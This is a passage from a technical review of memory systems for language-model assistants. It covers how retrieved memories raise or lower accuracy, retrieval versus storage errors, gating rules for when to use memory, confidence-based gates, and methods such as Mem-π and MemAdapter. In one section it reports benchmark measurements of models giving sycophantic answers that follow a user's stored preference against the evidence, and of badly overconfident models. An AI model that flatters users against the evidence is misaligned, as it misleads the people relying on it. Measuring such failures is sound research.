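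In *DyadMem*, models scored far lower with the full system than in the correct-memory arm, with an average gap of 42.9 points for open-weight models. According to the paper, this gap doesn't show how much each stage contributed, but separate tests found serious faults in the early stages. Open-weight models extracted only 15.1% of the facts they should have stored, and 84.1% of the deletions they proposed were wrong.

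The gap also includes changes in how readily a model answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of 20 models at extracting facts, but it scored 42.4% with the full system because it declined 42.1% of the questions. Every DyadMem question has an answer in the original conversation, but Gemini may have been right to decline when the search hadn't returned the evidence. In the table that compares user-related and agent-related questions, the row for a model with no memory is blank, so the gap can't show whether the system did net harm.

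The full system can score lower than the correct-memory arm because it misses necessary facts or adds misleading ones. Another arm could separate these causes by giving the reader the correct facts plus everything the system retrieved. If accuracy stays below the correct-memory score, the extra memories are reducing accuracy. If it returns to that score, the main problem was missing facts.

The developer can also remove one memory at a time to see which one causes an error, but a single test is unreliable. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* repeated such tests with the memory in a different place in the prompt. Agreement between the original and repeated tests on whether the memory helped, hurt or made no difference was 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two different reader models was 0.58. A memory that hurts one model in one position may be harmless to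 another model or in another position, so the developer needs several runs before blaming a specific memory.

### The dispute over which stage matters most

Yuan and colleagues argue that retrieval matters most. In March 2026 they combined three ways of storing conversations with three ways of searching them, and tested all nine combinations on 1,540 LoCoMo questions with GPT-5-mini:

| What the system stored | Embedding search | Keyword search | Both, then reranked |
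|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 77.9% | 59.2% | 81.1% |
| Extracted facts | 72.2% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
| Summaries | 70.1% | 62.7% | 73.3% |

Average accuracy differed by 20 points between the best and worst search methods. Yuan and colleagues write that the choice of what to store changed accuracy by only 3 to 8 points, but with keyword search the difference was 13 points. Their main conclusion still holds, because search had the larger effect overall.

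They attribute between 11% and 46% of all answers to retrieval failures, and only 4% to 8% to the reader's misuse of a relevant memory. However, they also count cases where the store never contained enough detail as retrieval failures, which Garg and colleagues would count as storage or summary errors. Some of the apparent disagreement between the two studies therefore comes from classifying the same errors differently.

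The study reports even less about answers that memory made worse. It defines a "harmful" category for them, but the table of results leaves it out. For the best combination, the published categories leave 14.4% of the questions unaccounted for, and these include both harmful changes and changes that didn't affect whether the answer was right. LoCoMo's low baseline suggests that few were harmful.

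Several results suggest that good retrieval isn't enough. Chen and Paracha tested whether a model followed a preference the user had stated earlier. GPT-4o-mini did so only 3.3% of the time, even though the full history, including the preference, was in the prompt. On LongMemEval, plain retrieval returned some text from the right conversation for 99% of the answerable questions, but the model answered only 67% of those correctly. That text may still lack the necessary detail, so the model wasn't responsible for all of these failures.

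Du, Mazza and colleagues have stronger evidence that the reader can cause errors. Their agent answered 83.2% of the questions correctly when it received all of the user's earlier messages directly, but only 44.1% when it also received the assistant's earlier replies, although the necessary facts were still in the prompt. In their tests of actual memory systems, however, incomplete retrieval was the main problem. The best system, Mem0, returned memories on the right subject for 90.1% of tasks but all the key facts for only 49.3%.

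They also found that the model that reads the memories can cause what looks like a retrieval failure. When they replaced Grok-4.3 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and kept the stored memories unchanged, the agent's average number of Mem0 searches per task rose from 1.7 to 8.1. The agent found more of the necessary facts, and a file-based memory replaced Mem0 as the best system.

Ren concludes that the small model's use of the passages limits the average answer, but this claim is stronger than the evidence supports. It rests on a test of a new search model and a similar test of reranking. The new search model raised the share of relevant passages for the Kenyan cases from 0.270 to 0.396, but the answers included no more of the key facts (0.125 before, 0.126 after). Even then, the three passages averaged only 2.13 out of 6 for relevance, so many probably lacked the details the answer needed. In another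 experiment, Ren did give the small model highly relevant passages, but scored only whether the answers stayed faithful to them, not whether they became more helpful.

For questions that depend on memory, the evidence favours fixing storage and retrieval first. When given only the right facts, most of the models in DyadMem answered at least 90% of questions correctly. Yuan and colleagues' best combination reached 81.1% even though only 29% of the memories it retrieved were relevant, so the reader model handled distractors well there.

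That order of priorities may not hold for questions the model can answer by itself. The system has no missing fact to find for these questions, and better search can return a more convincing distractor. None of these studies measures how much of the harm comes from retrieving unnecessary memories and how much from misusing them.

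## Deciding when to leave memory out

When memory would lower accuracy on a question, a system can leave it out. A gate is a rule or model that determines whether to include memory for each question. A good gate would leave out the Harbour Street note when the user asks for the capital of Australia and include it when the user asks for their old address. According to *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), deployed systems put everything the search returns into the prompt by default. Re-ranking by date and retiring superseded facts change which memories the reader receives, whereas a gate can withhold all of them.

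### The rule for one question

Memory can rescue an answer or lose it, so a gate should use memory when

chance of a rescue × value of a rescue > chance of a loss × cost of a loss

If only accuracy counts, correcting a wrong answer matters as much as spoiling a right one, so the rule is to use memory whenever it makes a right answer more likely. Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, also subtract a penalty for searching, so a tiny expected gain doesn't justify retrieval.

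The rule changes under the scoring described earlier, in which each wrong answer costs k points and an abstention costs nothing. The gate should then use memory when

increase in the chance of a right answer > k × increase in the chance of a wrong answer

If the model answers every question, more right answers mean fewer wrong ones, so the penalty makes no difference. The penalty matters when memory changes whether the model abstains. Without the Harbour Street note, the assistant abstains when asked where the user lives. If the note has a 70% chance of being current, using it raises the chance of a right answer by 0.7 and of a wrong one by 0.3. The gate should use the note if k = 1 but not if k = 4, because 4 × 0.3 is more than 0.7.

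Some gates include abstention as a separate option. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) tests one that answers once its confidence reaches 0.7 and otherwise searches, up to three times. If confidence is still below 0.7 after the third search, the gate abstains at 0.3 or below and escalates the question otherwise.

### The most a gate can gain

A perfect gate would use memory for every rescue and leave it out for every loss. Pandey's figures for the 7B model show how much this would help:

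| Policy | Ordinary search | Passages guaranteed to contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Always retrieve | 15.5% | 22.7% |
| Perfect gate | 25.0% | 30.4% |

With ordinary search, retrieval corrects the model's answers on 6.5% of questions but makes right answers wrong on 9.5%, so accuracy falls from 18.5% to 15.5%. A perfect gate, which would use retrieved passages only when they help, would raise accuracy to 25% by keeping the original 18.5% and adding the 6.5 points. Three-quarters of the answers would still be wrong, because a gate can't make the model better at using the passages.

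Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, prove a general version of this result. A perfect gate is right whenever either answer is right, so its accuracy equals that of never retrieving plus the rescues, and also that of always retrieving plus the losses. Its gain over the better of the two fixed policies is therefore exactly

min(rescued answers, lost answers) / n

With ordinary search, this is 6.5 points, the smaller of 6.5 and 9.5. A gate helps little if retrieval rarely makes a correct answer wrong or rarely makes a wrong answer correct.

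Chance can inflate this ceiling. In the earlier example of two identical runs without memory, 50 of 1,000 answers changed from right to wrong by chance, and another 50 changed from wrong to right. A "perfect gate" between those runs would score 45% instead of 40%, but no real gate could gain those five points. Estimating the ceiling properly requires repeated runs.

### What the gate has to predict

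On most questions, the gate's choice to include or omit retrieved text doesn't affect accuracy, because the model would be right either way or wrong either way. In Pandey's ordinary-search test, retrieval changed whether the answer was correct on about 16% of questions. For those, the gate has to predict, without access to the right answer, whether retrieval will correct a wrong answer or replace a right answer with a wrong one.

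It doesn't have to do so perfectly. Suppose a gate retrieves for 80% of the questions that retrieval would rescue and skips 80% of those it would lose. The 7B model would then score

18.5 + 0.8 × 6.5 − 0.2 × 9.5 = 21.8%

which is about half the possible gain. If the gate still caught 80% of the rescues but let through more than 55% of the losses, it would be less accurate than never retrieving.

Deciding when to retrieve takes more than predicting whether the model's own answer is right. The model may be wrong on a question for which the search finds nothing useful, and then retrieving makes no difference. Dong and colleagues show that a gate, which decides whether to retrieve for each question, does better than random selection that retrieves equally often only to the extent that it picks questions that gain more than average from retrieval.

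### Rules by question category

The simplest rule is to switch memory off for categories where an evaluation found that it lowers accuracy overall, as Mallen and colleagues did with a popularity threshold. In the previous section's invented example, leaving memory out for general knowledge and changed facts would raise accuracy from 64.5% to 70.0%. The rule adds no model calls if the system can recognize the category with little computation.

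Skipping retrieval selectively may improve accuracy only slightly. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval with Qwen2.5-32B on three sets of 500 medical questions. Retrieval raised accuracy by 2.4 points on a licensing exam and by 11.2 on specialist questions, but lowered it by 1.4 on general health and biology questions. Compared with always retrieving, a rule that skipped retrieval for the last set would add seven correct answers out of 1,500.

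Deciding by category whether to use retrieval also can't help when retrieval corrects some answers within a category and spoils others. Dong and colleagues found that giving Qwen3-8B five Wikipedia passages raised its accuracy on a set of trivia questions only from 54.1% to 55.5%. The passages corrected its answers to 14.7% of the questions but led it to miss 13.2% that it had answered correctly without them. To benefit in such cases, a system has to decide whether to use retrieval for each question individually.

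### The model's own confidence

Dong and colleagues decided when to retrieve passages by first having the model answer without them. They measured its confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. If confidence was low enough, the system retrieved passages and the model answered again. On the trivia questions, this method was 5.1 points more accurate than the best fixed or random policy under the same limit of two passages per question on average. That gain was about 30% of what a perfect allocation of passages could have achieved.

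The gate helped much less when the search was good. With small collections that usually contained the answer, the model lost at most 3.7% of answers when given five passages, and gating gained at most about a point once the budget allowed a passage for every question. Generating the extra answer also takes time. A gate choosing between no passage and one had to skip retrieval for 73% to 96% of questions, depending on the model and question set, to be faster than always retrieving.

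Commercial models often don't reveal token probabilities, so Sah and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence as a number. They tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 3,000 questions from six sets, with thresholds fixed in advance on other questions:

| Policy | Average score (word overlap, 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.401 |
| Always retrieve | 0.467 |
| Retrieve for as many questions as the gate, chosen at random | 0.459 |
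| Confidence gate | 0.483 |
| Perfect gate | 0.523 |

The gate scored 0.016 higher on average than always retrieving, a little under 30% of the possible gain, and used 28% more tokens because of the extra call. This gain may not come from gating. On one question set, the GPT-5.5 gate retrieved for all 500 questions, as the always-retrieve policy does, yet scored 0.015 higher. That difference must come from chance or failed requests, and it is about as large as the average gain. After correction for multiple tests, the gate did significantly better than always retrieving in two of 18 combinations of model and question set, and significantly worse in one.

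### When confidence fails

The models in that test were badly overconfident. GPT-5.5's average stated confidence was 85%, but only 36% of its answers exactly matched the reference. Exact matching is strict, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. But the absolute numbers don't matter for a gate with a tuned threshold. When Dong and colleagues recalibrated their confidence scores, none of the gate's decisions changed, because the questions stayed in the same order.

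The ranking of questions by confidence matters, but it is only moderately informative. For the choice between no passage and one, Dong and colleagues' models were less confident on a randomly chosen rescued question than on a randomly chosen lost one 63% to 74% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Confidence was little better than chance at predicting whether five passages would do better than one.

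She and her colleagues found a worse case. Qwen2.5-32B was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one 78% of the time on the licensing exam, but only 51% of the time on the specialist questions, where retrieval helped most. Sampling several answers, asking the model to rate its confidence, and applying five methods of correcting the scores didn't help. For five newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus, the figure on the specialist questions was between 41% and 61%. The researchers recommend retrieving by default unless someone has validated the confidence signal in that field.

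That is sensible advice for a field where the model knows little, but the evidence doesn't show that confidence gates fail in general. The percentages measure whether confidence predicts a right answer, not whether it predicts that retrieval will help. The results for the newer models don't include their accuracy with retrieval, so we can't tell how much accuracy a gate would have lost. And Qwen2.5-32B answered only 14.8% of the specialist questions correctly without retrieval, so a gate could have preserved few right answers.

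### A trained decision

Developers can also train a model to decide whether to retrieve, instead of relying on its confidence. An early example is Self-RAG, which Asai and colleagues introduced in 2023. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), Self-RAG trains the model to produce "reflection tokens" that indicate whether it needs retrieval, whether a passage is relevant and whether the answer is supported.

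More recent gates are often separate from the reader. *CALM* (2026) trains a small network to judge each retrieved memory, using examples of relevant memories that are outdated, conflict with other memories or come from the wrong time. *Mem-π* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model that either writes advice for an agent, based on what the model has learned about past tasks, or writes none.

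For each training task, the agent makes one attempt without advice and several with different pieces of advice. Training then uses the difference

Δ = result without advice − average result with advice

where a success counts as 1 and long advice loses a little. If Δ is positive, the advice model becomes more likely to decline on similar tasks. If it is negative, the model becomes more likely to give advice, and favours the advice that worked best. The training therefore targets the quantity in the decision rule directly.

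With GPT-5.4-mini as the agent, Mem-π raised the average success rate across four benchmarks from 45.3% without memory to 55.4%. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, it raised the rate from 27.1% to 43.1%, while plain retrieval of stored hints reached 31.4%. Mem-π supplied no memory on about 71% of the WebArena tasks that the agent nearly always solved by itself and on about 13% of the hardest tasks.

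In one task, the agent had to find the best way to store 40 game cards. It failed when plain retrieval returned a hint that narrowed the search to "game card case", but succeeded when Mem-π returned no hint. This was one of ten tasks that the agent solved alone and with Mem-π but not with plain retrieval. Alone, the agent solved only about 45 of the 165 test tasks (27.1%), so with plain retrieval it failed at least a fifth of those.

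It is less clear how much of the overall gain comes from declining to give advice. An earlier version of the model that always gave advice reached 35.0% on WebArena, but the later training also improved the advice. Removing the paired attempts from training lowered the score by 4.8 points, though this may also have affected both the advice and the decision to decline. A fairer test would force the finished model to give advice every time. The reported gains by difficulty are also puzzling, since they range from 1.3 to 9.7 points while the overall gain is 16.0.

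### Comparing the two answers

A system can also produce both answers and choose between them afterwards, as Kashani Motlagh and colleagues' trained selector did. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMargin*, do this without training. Their method uses the model's own probabilities to score the answer without passages, D, and the answer with them, R:

score = [ℓ(R | question) − ℓ(D | question)] + 0.5 × [b(R) − b(D)]

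ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and b is how much more probable the answer becomes when the question accompanies the passages than with the passages alone. The first part is higher the more plausible the model finds R, compared with D, from what it learned in training. The second gives little credit to a name that is merely prominent in the passages. The system picks R if the score is above −1.5. The threshold is below zero presumably because the model nearly always prefers D when it sees only the question.

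On two sets of multi-step questions, Llama 3.1 8B averaged a word-overlap score of 37.3 out of 100 without retrieval, 36.3 with it, and 42.6 when the method chose between the two answers. For all three Llama models, the method scored higher on both sets than always retrieving or never retrieving. All three models date from 2024, and the method needs token probabilities, which Sah and colleagues couldn't get from any of the commercial models they tested. It also saves no time, because it retrieves for every question and answers each one twice.

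### MemAdapter: limiting what a memory may influence

All these gates either include memory in the prompt or leave it out. *Memadapter*, from October 2026, argues that this is too crude. If the user is a cardiologist, an assistant can reasonably use technical terms to explain a new guideline, but when it compares two treatments for a patient, the user's profession is not evidence that the treatment the user prefers is better.

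The researchers used 75 questions, 25 each from MemSyco-Bench, PersistBench and MemTrapBench. They checked by hand that every memory was accurate and relevant, and that each question could be answered without it. Adding the memories cut the number of correct answers from 72 (96.0%) to 58 (77.3%). Of the 72 answers that had been right, 14 (19.4%) changed to the wrong answer the memory suggested, and no wrong answers became right. A 14-to-0 split would occur by chance about once in 8,000 tests. However, the researchers picked and sometimes rewrote the questions to isolate this effect, so 19.4% isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

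Their method, MemAdapter, keeps all the retrieved memories and works in three steps:

1. For each memory, the model imagines various tasks in which it might come up, and works out when it should affect the answer and when it shouldn't.
2. It compares these conditions with the actual question and writes an instruction for each memory, stating what the memory may support and what it can't justify.
3. It answers using the question, the evidence, the memories and the instructions, and checks that each part of the answer has a source.

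These are the average accuracies on MemSyco-Bench:

| Memory system | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: without / with MemAdapter | GPT-5.6-sol: without / with | Qwen3-8B: without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 70.4% / 89.9% | 85.4% / 88.6% | 36.9% / 86.5% |
| A-MEM | 71.9% / 90.5% | 85.8% / 89.0% | 38.6% / 86.5% |
| MemoryBank | 63.3% / 88.6% | 77.4% / 87.0% | 37.5% / 80.4% |
| Mem0 | 49.4% / 85.5% | 64.5% / 87.1% | 31.1% / 84.5% |
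| LightMem | 37.0% / 86.9% | 46.9% / 86.9% | 24.7% / 85.7% |

MemAdapter raised DeepSeek's score with plain retrieval from 59.3% to 79.0% on the factual questions. The table has no run without memory, but Xiang and colleagues had measured 74.3% for the same model without it, so MemAdapter seems to have removed the net harm on those questions.

With plain retrieval, the much simpler remedy of warning that memories may contain misconceptions raised DeepSeek's average to 87.1%, most of the way to MemAdapter's 89.9%. Three rounds of ordinary reflection reached 84.2%. MemAdapter's advantage was far larger with Mem0 and LightMem. When a preference conflicted with evidence, DeepSeek scored 4.3% with LightMem alone, at most 0.3% with each of four other remedies, and 97.0% with MemAdapter. Scores that close to zero suggest a problem with the evidence or the scoring in the other conditions, not only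 the model's overreliance on memories.

On PersistBench, MemAdapter cut DeepSeek's sycophancy failure rate from 76.5–82.0% to 51.0–58.5%. It helped less with irrelevant memories. Self-ReCheck, a filter that removes memories the model judges irrelevant, left fewer cross-domain failures than MemAdapter with four of the five memory systems. On MemTrapBench, MemAdapter almost eliminated failures in which the model carried old output formats into new tasks, but with plain retrieval it didn't help on problems that needed a new method.

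It also made some useful memories less effective. On questions that called for personalization, GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 70.7% with plain retrieval and from 79.7% to 70.7% with A-MEM, though it rose slightly with two other systems. DeepSeek failed to properly use a needed memory in 9% of cases with LightMem and MemAdapter, up from 3%. With the other systems, the change was at most three points in either direction, which is small enough to be due to chance with 100 questions.

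### Skipping memory that the question needed

Every gate will sometimes leave out something useful. On one set of questions, Sah and colleagues' gate retrieved for only 45% of Gemini's questions, and Gemini scored 0.368, compared with 0.415 when it always retrieved. Filters that remove individual memories can also leave out useful information. On MemSyco-Bench questions about the limits of a preference, DeepSeek answered 79.0% correctly with plain retrieval, but 57.7% with Self-ReCheck and 51.7% with a trained filter called MemGate. Both filters probably removed details that the questions depended on. MemAdapter, which removes nothing, reached 94.0%.

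Without memory, a model can correctly answer almost no questions about the user's own history, so the system should use memory for them unless wrong answers carry a heavy penalty. For general-knowledge questions that the model already answers reliably, skipping memory lowers accuracy only slightly, if at all. A developer can set these defaults by category and use a confidence gate only for categories where memory corrects some answers and makes others wrong.

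### Whether better readers will make gates unnecessary

If a model always ignored misleading text, adding memories would never turn its correct answers into wrong ones, and a gate would save only time and tokens. Some results point that way. With plain retrieval, MemAdapter added 50 points for Qwen3-8B but only 3 for GPT-5.6-sol, which already used most memories correctly.

But a stronger model also has more right answers to lose. In Dong and colleagues' tests on trivia questions, adding five Wikipedia passages slightly helped Qwen3-8B but lowered the 32-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 68.2% to 61.6%. With the passages, the larger model missed 15.8% of the questions after answering them correctly without help, and corrected its answers to 9.2%. Ren's medical assistant showed the same pattern. Both tests used fairly small open models, so they are weak evidence about the best commercial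 ones.

Wang and colleagues report that Mem-π's gains shrink as the agent gets stronger. On simulated household tasks, it added 11.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent and 6.3 for GPT-5.4-mini. But it fixed about 43% of each agent's failures, so its advice was about as useful to both. The gain was smaller for GPT-5.4-mini because that agent had only about half as many failures to fix.
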